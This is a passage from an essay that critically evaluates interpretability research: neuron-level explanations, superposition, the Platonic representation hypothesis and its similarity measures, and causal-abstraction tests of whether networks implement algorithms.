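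From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have a single main job, though many also have minor related uses. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. That year, the median neuron in the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

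Newer models and better tools may explain much of the difference, but the unit of counting matters too. In many current language models, a neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, so its activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Each sign is called a pole. If a neuron is strongly positive on text about taxes and strongly negative on text about whales, the neuron is polysemantic, but each of its poles is clean. Counting poles is reasonable because the two signs push later layers in opposite directions. However, two unrelated features at opposite ends of one dimension are the simplest form of superposition in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. To treat the 90% as evidence against superposition, we would need to know how often a neuron's two poles are unrelated.

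Cammarata adds a note on how much the 90% figure depends on thresholds and on what people count as one thing. His Titanic neuron responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. Suppose texts about the Titanic give activations of 6 to 10, other voyages 3 to 5, and steam engines 1 to 2. If we ignore activations below 5.5, the neuron responds to one topic. With a cut-off of 2.5 it responds to two, and with 0.5 to three. He thinks the exact number matters little and that the important question is why things share a neuron. If he is right, the 90% figure is weak evidence, and the case depends on whether the things that share a neuron are really related.

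### Could anyone fail to find a connection?

A neuron might fire for both violins and staircases. A violin's neck ends in a carved spiral, and some staircases are spirals. Violinists also practise scales, and "scale" comes from a Latin word for a ladder or staircase. Finding these connections required no data about any neuron.

A rough calculation shows how quickly chains of this sort become worthless. Suppose there are 100,000 concepts, each plainly related to 50 others at random. One link leads from a given concept to 50 others, two links to about 2,500, and three links to 125,000, which is more than there are. Allowing for overlaps, the chance that a chain of d links joins two random concepts is about

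1 − e^(−50ᵈ/100,000).

If recursive generalization guaranteed a chain, finding one would multiply its odds against an arbitrary mixture by 1 divided by this chance:

| Links allowed | Chance of a chain between random concepts | Bayes factor from finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 2,000 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 40 |
| 3 | 71% | 1.4 |
| 4 | nearly 100% | 1.0 |

Real associations cluster, so long chains would reach fewer concepts than this. But people can relate things by sound, shape, use or history, so 50 may be too low.

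The path from "iy" to "do it yourself" has two links, which would be respectable evidence if someone had limited the number of links beforehand. Branching makes the test easier to pass, though, because a new input only has to connect to one of the things the neuron already covers. If the neuron covers ten things, the chance that a random input will connect in two links rises from 2.5% to about 22%. So a chain can always be found unless there is a limit on its length and on what counts as a link.

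Researchers could measure this freedom with a null baseline. They would mix pairs of inputs that strongly activate the same neuron with pairs drawn from different neurons, then ask judges who don't know which is which to look for short chains. Only the difference between the two success rates would count as evidence.

Some of Cammarata's explanations are already more specific than a chain of associations. Many of the apparently unrelated inputs to the Titanic neuron turned out to come just before the word "boat". His tool did not detect this because it used only the preceding text. A researcher can test such an explanation on new sentences that have nothing to do with the Titanic and are cut off just before "boat".

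### What shrinking and training should show

The essay also makes claims about how neurons change, and these can be shown false without judging a chain. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found that the smaller networks had coarser categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had neurons for particular kinds. If a network used superposition to cope with a shortage of neurons, its neurons should instead have combined unrelated things.

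Anyone who repeats this could decide in advance how to measure relatedness. ImageNet, the collection of photographs InceptionV1 was trained on, takes its categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a tree. For each neuron, a researcher could measure how far apart in the tree the categories that activate it most are, and compare that with the distance between randomly chosen categories. If the distances in small networks approached the random level, Cammarata would be wrong.

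A success would count against the original toy model, whose features occurred independently, but less against later versions of superposition. In the network that Prieto and colleagues trained, related words clustered most clearly when dimensions were few, so a neuron shared by many kinds of car would also fit those versions. A researcher could separate the two accounts by testing whether the small network still distinguishes taxis from sports cars. If it has merged them into one category, no decoder will recover the difference from the layer. A successful decoder wouldn't prove superposition either, since a neuron for cars and another for yellow things could together identify a taxi. To support superposition, the decoder would have to succeed where no such combination of readable neurons explains the result.

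Recursive generalization also implies an order of events. The neuron for "iy" should respond to "diy" before it responds to "do it yourself", and researchers can check this in models whose developers saved copies during training. A neuron that acquired a distant response without intermediate ones would be a counterexample. Cammarata reports that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. When he retrained the original InceptionV1, he avoided picking easy cases by following the least legible neurons he could find, and he concluded that they had spread into reasonable neighbouring territory. However, "reasonable" still needs a definition.

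### Two hundred neurons for a verb

Some of the evidence for neurons is older than the essay. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the next verb should be "does" rather than "do", although the nearest noun, "managers", is plural. For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to choose the most influential units and 40 other pairs to test the choice.

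Their score, m, was the difference between the values that the model gives to the right and wrong verb forms. They replaced the activation of every unit outside the chosen set, or circuit, with its average, and calculated

faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing)),

where "nothing" means that every unit has its average activation. If the whole model scores 5, nothing scores 1 and the circuit alone scores 4.8, faithfulness is 0.95. They also did the reverse, replacing only the circuit, which should bring the score down to that of "nothing" if the circuit contains everything that matters.

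A circuit of about 200 neurons, out of roughly 460,000 in the model, was enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits made of SAE features had to be about the same size. Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers questions that require it to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons represented steps such as city to state, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

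Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs, but Arora and colleagues brought neurons level with them by changing the measurement. They measured the neurons' activations instead of the outputs that the next weight matrix produces by mixing those activations. This alone made circuits about 100 times smaller. They also used a better way to estimate each neuron's influence. Changing the measurement until an awkward gap closed made the information bottleneck results very hard to interpret. But Arora and colleagues used the influence estimates only to choose the circuit, which they then tested in the original model on sentences they hadn't used to choose it. A poor estimate could therefore have made them miss a small circuit, but it couldn't have made a small circuit pass the test if it didn't work.

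The experiment supports using neurons as units for tracing a computation. It doesn't show that each neuron has only one function, because a neuron that helps with verbs might do something unrelated when the model processes a recipe.

### Descriptions that predict activations

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) addressed that gap. All five authors, including Cammarata, are at Goodfire. They named three findings that would have counted against neurons: that single neurons rarely play an identifiable role, that no short description covers the inputs that produce their extreme activations, or that descriptions can't predict when and how strongly they fire. By Popper's standard this is a good start, though "short" and "rarely" are open to interpretation.

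Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer's neurons are divided into groups called experts and a router selects a few groups for each token. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the selected experts' activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of the neurons' influence came from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This gives Cammarata a reason to ignore weak activations that doesn't depend on whether doing so makes neurons look cleaner. But a small average increase in loss can hide a large effect on rare text, and rare behaviour is often what people want to monitor.

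To find out what a neuron does, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron's main mode concerned Colorado, and a rare one concerned tornadoes. The method counts these separately because the neuron works differently in each case. This improves on looking for chains of meaning, since a person could easily relate the two by noting that tornadoes occur in Colorado.

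The number of modes still needs a null baseline, because any method that groups patterns may find a few groups in almost anything, including a random mixture of neurons. Tigges and colleagues included a set of random directions as this baseline, and the strength of their claim about modes depends on how much the neurons differ from these directions.

AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers used the descriptions in three tests:

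- A second model judged from the description whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model guessed the neuron's activation token by token. Putting the guesses in place of a neuron that the researchers had switched off repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired, where the activations were high.
- Models wrote new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

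The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because random passages are easy to tell apart from those that fire the neuron. Suppose a neuron fires only on Colorado, half the test passages fire it, and 2% of the random ones mention some US state. The description "mentions a US state" would be far too broad but still right 99% of the time. Testing it on passages about Utah and Wyoming would expose the mistake. An incomplete description can also score well. Omitting a second trigger that accounts for one in twenty of the firing passages lowers its accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points.

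Testing a description on newly written text is riskier, because the existing data doesn't guarantee success. But a neuron with two unrelated triggers would pass even if its description included only one of them. Simulation is probably the best of the three tests, because it penalizes wrong guesses about activation strength as well as missed inputs. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are polysemantic.

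### What a neuron writes

In a transformer, a running total called the residual stream carries information from layer to layer. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the stream, multiplied by its activation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) therefore examines what neurons add as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds "John" in both cases, which connects inputs that otherwise look unrelated.

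They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is evidence against a simple version of superposition. If a neuron stood for both cats and cars, its output, being fixed, would normally add a little "car" every time it responded to a cat. But the finding needn't contradict earlier reports of polysemantic neurons, because it rests on a different definition. By the old test, which looks at inputs, the "John" neuron is still polysemantic.

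This new definition has consequences that researchers can test by intervention. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

The 1% figure also depends on the J-lens, a tool from Anthropic that reads out the concepts in a layer's state as words. The J-lens averages the effects of small changes over many positions in text, and Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. It might also miss a concept that has no convenient word. So a fair audit would also test the method on artificial neurons that add two known concepts, to measure how often it detects both.

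In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons as practical tools. The neurons they chose detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. As with SAEs, these results show more about whether the tool is useful than whether a theory is true, but the neurons needed no training beyond the model's own.

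### Twenty-three models

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning they use all their neurons on every token, and six were mixture-of-experts models. The test kept the strongest activations on each token, set the others to zero, and found how many activations a model needed to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%.

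In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose:

| Dense family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
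| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Both trends are real. The limit of 2.9% may exaggerate the rise a little. Larger models usually have a lower baseline loss, so the same percentage allows them a smaller absolute increase.

The model that Goodfire tested also looks less sparse under a different count. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but left intact an extra expert that is always on. When inneratom-ai counted that expert too, the share of active neurons kept rose to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the router sorts tokens, since sorting them with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. This may not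 hold for the model Goodfire tested, because its router depends much less on what the token is.

None of this tests whether 90% of neuron poles have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to examine next. A model could use a few neurons that are hard to describe or many that are easy to describe. But 286,000 neurons for one token is a lot to read, even if every one has a perfect label. That helps explain how Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center could write, as *Media Monitor* reports, that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure doesn't directly conflict with Cammarata's 90%, because Hilton's is about how a model works and Cammarata's is about labels for its parts. Hilton complained that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field, and readers who take the 90% as the share of a model that people now understand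 would be badly misled.

### Crowding between the neurons

Superposition may be common in one part of a transformer and rare in another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that something like it occurs in the residual stream but not among the neurons. The stream might need it more because it has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, roughly 460,000 neurons all add to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, about one for every 112 neurons.

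Linsefors gives three further reasons. Superposition everywhere would create too much noise, correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile, and a Goodfire method called VPD, which splits a network's weights into simpler parts, found fewer active parts than there are neurons. She limits the claim to well-trained models that are close to full capacity, because a network with spare capacity doesn't have to compress anything.

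This version is more useful than a general claim that networks use superposition, because it would be wrong if a sound method found many more separate computations in a layer than the layer has neurons. But it is hard to decide which method is sound. The number of SAE features depends on the size of the dictionary, and the number of parts VPD finds could depend on its settings too. Linsefors's view also fits the finding of Arora and colleagues that circuits became 100 times smaller when they used neurons instead of the mixed outputs that go into the stream. However, that result was already public, and it can be explained without superposition. The non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives single neurons a special role that single dimensions of the stream don't have.

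If Linsefors is right, readable neurons solve only part of the problem, because neurons in different layers communicate through the crowded stream. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied the resulting false connections in a one-layer transformer. They started from the standard view that neurons are polysemantic and used learned features as their units, but the same difficulty would arise even if each neuron had a single meaning. Two units that are never active together can have a large weight between them because their directions overlap, so someone reading the weights would see a connection that does nothing useful. Turner and colleagues therefore scored each weight by its effect on the model's output and by whether that effect helps, which requires running the model on real text. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata accepts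 that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

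## The Platonic representation hypothesis: convergence and the choice of similarity measure

Superposition and the single-neuron theory both describe how one network stores information. Other theories concern what separately trained networks have in common. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and their colleagues at OpenAI suggested that such networks develop similar features and circuits, a claim they called universality. They had found curve-detecting neurons in several image classifiers, but they called the claim speculative. If it is true, much of what researchers learn about one network also applies to others.

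*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the bolder claim that networks trained on different data, for different purposes and even on different modalities (kinds of input, such as images and text) "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, images and captions are the shadows, and Huh and colleagues expect larger models trained on more varied tasks to recover more of the world behind them. Networks could converge in this sense without sharing a single neuron or circuit, because the hypothesis concerns only which inputs the networks treat as similar.

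Huh and colleagues made this exact for an idealized world in which every event has one image and one caption. A network that learns to tell whether two observations a and b occurred close together can end up with a representation in which their similarity is, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If a and b each have a probability of 10% and occur together 4% of the time, the value is log 4. If they are unrelated, they occur together 1% of the time and the value is 0. Images and captions correspond one to one in this world, so the probabilities are the same for both, and a vision model and a language model would agree about every similarity.

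Philosophical critics have asked what models are converging to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that a statistical model of reality isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes a modest reading of the hypothesis, that models come to share statistical structure, from a stronger one, that they recover the structure of reality itself. Experiments that compare models only with one another can support the modest reading at most. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues propose astronomy as a test of the stronger reading, since astronomers already have physical descriptions of galaxies to compare the models with.

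### Counting shared neighbours

Two networks usually have different numbers of dimensions, so researchers can't compare their activations number by number, but they can compare which inputs lie close together in each network. For each input, Huh and colleagues found the k nearest neighbours in each model, counted how many neighbours the two models shared, and divided by k. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average of these fractions over all inputs.

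Suppose there are five pictures with captions, k is 2, and each model places them along a line:

| Item | Position in vision model | Position in language model | Nearest two, vision | Nearest two, language | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 0 | 8 | dog, cat | dog, cat | 2 |
| Dog | 1 | 6 | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 |
| Cat | 3 | 5 | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | 2 |
| Banana | 7 | 12 | taxi, cat | wolf, dog | 0 |
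| Taxi | 8 | 0 | banana, cat | cat, dog | 1 |

The models share 7 of 10 neighbours, for a score of 0.7, but unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) = 0.5 on average. The cat is a neighbour of the taxi in both models only because there are so few alternatives.

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and set k to 10. They compared every layer of each vision model with every layer of each language model and kept the highest score for each pair of models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models. But the highest score for any pair was only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance, so fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or a major difference.

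Later work gives a better idea of what counts as a high score. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues found scores above 0.3 between vision and language models on datasets with cleaner captions, and about 0.5 between models of the same modality. Oddly, CLIP and SigLIP 2, which were trained to match images with captions, scored lower than the best pairs of separately trained models.

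The evidence for convergence also depends on the choice of similarity measure. Huh and colleagues disclosed in an appendix that they first tried centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs, and found only a very weak trend toward convergence. They argued that models need not agree on exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. The argument is reasonable, but they made it after seeing the result, so the trend they reported with a different measure is partly an accommodation of the data. Applying the measure they adopted to later models is a fairer test.

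### Three exceptions

Huh and colleagues listed several exceptions in the original paper, before other groups began to test the hypothesis. One was information that exists in only one modality. A caption can't convey everything about watching a solar eclipse, and a photograph can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggested that such gaps limit agreement, and found that more detailed captions raised the scores.

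This exception limits the claim as long as people test it, but it could protect the claim from refutation if they blamed every low score on missing information. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested it with captions of up to 500 words. Agreement stopped improving at 100–250 words. On a measure that ranks the distances between all pairs of images, it reached only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models. Missing detail therefore explains part of the gap, but probably not most of what remains with longer captions.

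They also excluded specialized systems, such as one that only predicts protein structures. This follows from their explanation of convergence, that few representations work well for many tasks at once. This exclusion limits the claim's scope if researchers decide how general a system is before comparing it with others. Otherwise, a defender could dismiss any system that fails to converge as specialized. Huh and colleagues had a measure of generality for 78 vision models, the number of tasks in a standard collection that each could solve, and the models that solved more tasks were more alike.

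The third caveat in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" is that developers share habits, hardware and a preference for human-like systems. This is a rival explanation, since these shared influences would produce the same convergence even if reality did not push models towards a common representation. By Musgrave's test, convergence among today's models is weak evidence for the Platonic explanation. Convergence between models with very different designs and little shared training data would be stronger evidence.

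Huh and colleagues also said that robotics had not yet shown the same convergence. Unless they specify a date or an amount of data by which it should appear, no result in robotics can count against their hypothesis.

### Translation without a dictionary

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tested what they called the strong version of the hypothesis. This version covers only networks with the same modality and training objective, but it makes a stronger claim about them, that researchers should be able to learn a translation between two networks' representations without any matched examples.

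They used text embedding models, which turn a passage into a list of numbers. For each pair of models, they trained a translator on one model's embeddings of a million passages and the other's embeddings of a million different passages. The training rewarded translations that a second network couldn't distinguish from real embeddings, that could be translated back to the original embedding, and that kept the embeddings of similar texts similar. When the two models came from different underlying networks, the translated embedding was closer to the correct embedding than to any of the other 8,191 candidates for 82–100% of new passages. A method that left the embeddings unchanged did no better than chance on these pairs.

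In 2024 Huh and colleagues wrote that convergence might make it possible to map between domains without paired data. This prediction succeeded when Jha and colleagues translated between text embedding models that way. But researchers had already translated single words between languages without paired data, and a more modest theory, that models trained on similar text organize it similarly, implies the same result. Convergence would also imply that better models are easier to translate between, which Jha and colleagues didn't test.

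The translators did worse on unfamiliar material. On medical records, accuracy ranged from 1% to 60% between models with different underlying networks, and from 0% to 72% for translations to or from CLIP, which also learned from images. The strong version did not predict which pairs would fail. Training was also so unstable that Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. That is a fair way to test whether a translation exists, but with training this unstable, a failed attempt is poor evidence that none does.

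### Correcting for width and depth

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons why larger models can look more alike than they are. Larger models tend to be wider, with more dimensions per layer. CKA arranges the similarities between all inputs in a table for each model, subtracts the averages, and calculates

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖),

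where K and L are the two tables, ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K‖ and ‖L‖ are the tables' overall sizes. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated points are nearly perpendicular, so each input is similar to itself and to almost nothing else. If that is true in both models, the tables match even when the models have nothing in common.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the average CKA between two models after shuffling the inputs of one: √(d₁d₂)/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs and d₁ and d₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions the models use. With 1,024 inputs, this chance level is about 0.05 for two models that each use 50 dimensions and about 0.39 for two that each use 400. The chance level for shared neighbours depends only on n and the number of neighbours compared, k, so width doesn't affect it.

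Depth matters because researchers usually report the best match between a layer of one model and a layer of the other. A vision model with 24 layers and a language model with 32 have 768 such pairs, any of which could match well by chance, though the pairs aren't all independent because neighbouring layers are similar. If the language model has 80 layers, there are 1,920 pairs.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions, so that each image had a random partner, and repeating the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. They did this hundreds of times and took the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceeded as a threshold, τ. The calibrated score is

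(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the observed score is below τ. They then measured how strongly each score was correlated with the language models' ability:

| Similarity measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA, which omits each input's similarity to itself | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Shared neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
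| Shared neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in shared neighbours survived, but much of the trend in CKA disappeared. Gröger and colleagues still found that every pair of models scored above chance on both kinds of measure, but they no longer had evidence that overall similarity grows with ability. They also found that models matched in which inputs were neighbours but not in how close those neighbours were. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, named after Plato's student, that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

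Shi and colleagues point out that the correction may itself distort the trend, because the layers with the highest chance level are not necessarily the ones that match best. For example, a small model with a best CKA of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.10 would get a calibrated score of 0.33, while a large model with a best CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.30 would get 0.29, so calibration would make the large model look less similar than the small one. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues chose the middle or last layer in advance, the direction of the trend did not change. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

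Their explanation doesn't seem to cover unbiased CKA. Its chance level is zero for every pair of layers, so calibration should barely change it, yet Gröger and colleagues report that calibration removed its trend too. Neither result is settled until this discrepancy is explained.

### How local is local?

Koepke and colleagues challenged the part of the hypothesis that had survived earlier criticism. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, a picture's ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of the collection, and many are included only because nothing more similar is available, as when a cat is among the neighbours of a taxi. In a larger collection, a vision model might pick out cars photographed from the same angle, while a language model picks out cars of the same make.

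Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million pictures and kept k, the number of nearest neighbours compared, at 10. The score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the measure still worked. When they instead counted the nearest 1%, the score for vision and language stayed stable, but 1% of 15 million is 150,000 pictures. Among a million pictures, the trend with language-model ability disappeared for the nearest ten and returned for the nearest 1%. Vision and language models seem to agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently.

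Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models did not fit the 2024 trend line when ability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst and colleagues replied that the Wikipedia captions were too noisy. Across 21 language models, they found that scores on a general-knowledge test had a correlation of 0.46 with alignment on those captions, but 0.66 with alignment on detailed captions written by people. When they shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, the correlation was still 0.59, so caption quality seems to matter more than length. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) adds that correcting for the wording of individual captions changes which models look most aligned.

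The caption defence therefore has some independent support. But Herbst and colleagues again used 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours, so their result does not cover close neighbours in a large collection. They also found no significant correlation with a test of mathematical problem-solving, for which Huh and colleagues had reported a relationship in 2024. They explain this by saying that mathematics depends less on knowledge that images and text share. This explanation would be more convincing if they used it to predict which other tests will show no correlation.

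### Whether the narrower claim is an improvement

Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that the Aristotelian hypothesis is weaker than the Platonic one. Models that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours, but the reverse doesn't hold. Narrowing the hypothesis to the claim that held up after calibration deserves no credit by itself, especially since Huh and colleagues had already found the trend clearer for small neighbourhoods.

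Gröger and colleagues tested the narrower claim in a new setting by comparing language models with video models. For the two larger video models, shared neighbours increased with language-model ability, while calibrated CKA showed no trend. These results are a modest success for the narrower claim in a new setting. Shared neighbours showed no such trend for the two smaller video models. Gröger and colleagues suggested that these models were too weak to show it, but that explanation needs its own test.

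The revision is therefore modestly progressive if "local" means the nearest 1% or so. If "local" means the closest few neighbours in a large collection, the results of Koepke and colleagues count against the revision. The hypothesis doesn't specify a scale, and a defender who chose one after each experiment could always find a neighbourhood large enough for the models to agree.

A fair test would fix the 1% scale, the layers and a set of detailed captions in advance, and use only models released afterwards. If shared neighbours did not increase with the models' ability, the claim of local convergence would have failed under the conditions most favourable to it.

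## Claims that a network implements an algorithm, and the limits of testing them

Measures of similarity can show that two networks group the same inputs together, but not how either network gets from an input to an output. Researchers often want to know those steps, and might claim, for example, that a language model adds 27 and 64 by adding the last digits, carrying a one and then adding the first digits. They commonly test such claims with causal abstraction, in which they change a step in the algorithm and the corresponding part of the network, then check whether both give the same new answer. The difficulty is deciding which part of the network corresponds to which step.

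### Swapping one variable

The test needs an algorithm with named intermediate variables, such as the carried one. It also needs an alignment map, which translates a layer's activations into values for those variables and back again. The researcher picks two inputs, a base and a source. In the algorithm, she replaces one variable's value on the base input with its value on the source input, then finishes the calculation. In the network, she does the same to whatever the map assigns to that variable. This is an interchange intervention, and the usual score is the interchange-intervention accuracy:

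IIA = (pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's) / (pairs tested).

One example is a network that receives two bits, p and q, and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they don't. Its hidden layer has two neurons, h₁ = p + q and h₂ = p − q, and its output is the absolute value of h₂. The proposed algorithm stores p in a variable V, then compares V with q.

Let the base be p = 1, q = 0 and the source p = 0, q = 1. The algorithm takes V = 0 from the source, compares it with the base's q, which is also 0, and outputs 0. In the network, the activations (h₁, h₂) are (1, 1) for the base and (1, −1) for the source. The result depends on where the researcher thinks V is:

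| Proposed location of V | Activations after the swap | Output (should be 0) | IIA over all 16 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (1, 1) | 1 | 50% |
| h₂ | (1, −1) | 1 | 50% |
| (h₁ + h₂)/2 | (0, 0) | 0 | 100% |

The last location works because (h₁ + h₂)/2 equals p, and swapping it leaves (h₁ − h₂)/2, which equals q, unchanged. The 50% scores are uninformative because swapping h₁ never affects the output, which still matches the algorithm's whenever the base and the source have the same p.

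Trained networks also tend to spread a variable over several neurons. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that classified two pairs of objects by whether they showed the same relation, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. (This is Atticus Geiger, not the Geiger who reviewed the information bottleneck experiments.) The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. No groups of neurons corresponded to the algorithm's variables, but a rotation of activation space revealed them. Researchers find such rotations with distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find the rotation where swaps in the network give the algorithm's answers as often as possible.

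### Why an unrestricted map can fit anything

Researchers therefore train the map to produce the very matches that they count as evidence, so it matters how flexible the map is. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets five conditions:

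- The possible inputs form a list, which may be endless, as with texts.
- No layer gives two inputs the same state.
- In every layer, there are states that lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second condition, if we ignore rounding.

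A machine that only looks up answers shows how the proof works. For the same two-bit task, it enters one of four states and reads the output from a table. We give each state two labels, V and a remainder R, and an interchange replaces V but keeps R:

| Input (p, q) | State | Output | Labels (V, R) if V stores p | Labels (V, R) if V stores the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | A | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
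| 0, 1 | B | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | C | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | D | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

With the first labels, the machine seems to store p and then compare it with q. If the base is C and the source has V = 0, the new label is (0, 0), which belongs to state A and gives the correct output, 0. With the second labels, the machine seems to work out the answer at once and then repeat it. Both algorithms get an IIA of 100% on the same machine.

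Some algorithms need more than four states. Suppose V is 1 only when both bits are 1, and the algorithm outputs 1 if at least one bit is 1 and V is 0. Only state D has V = 1. The machine has no state for the combinations created by moving V = 1 into A, B or C, or V = 0 into D. But if it had four more states that it never normally entered, three with output 0 and one with output 1, we could assign them to these combinations and get 100% again.

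A real network has unlimited spare states because its activations can take any value. Sutter and colleagues relabel the states that normally occur so that every coordinate identifies the whole state. They then map each combination of coordinate values that only a swap can create to a spare state that produces the algorithm's output, so the map computes V and the network doesn't have to.

The theorem guarantees that such a map exists but not that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps on the Pythia language models. A typical text introduced Juana and Kristi and ended with "Kristi gave it to", so the correct next word was "Juana". The proposed algorithm's only variable recorded whether the giver was named first or second. With flexible maps, which were small neural networks, the IIA reached 100% on models whose weights were still random. With linear maps, it came close to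 100% only on the fully trained model and roughly followed the model's own accuracy.

The theorem doesn't cover random models, since they can't solve the task, but the same trick probably explains the result. A random model still has some states that lead to "Juana" and others that lead to "Kristi", and the map only has to send each swapped state to one that leads to the right name. If a random network scores as well as a trained one, the score isn't evidence for or against the claim that training produced the algorithm.

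In practice, flexible maps did not fit every algorithm. In a small network for comparing pairs, every map stayed near 50% accuracy for an algorithm that copied the first object into a variable. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their maps, and further experiments suggested that the network did contain the information about the first object.

### The rock that runs every program

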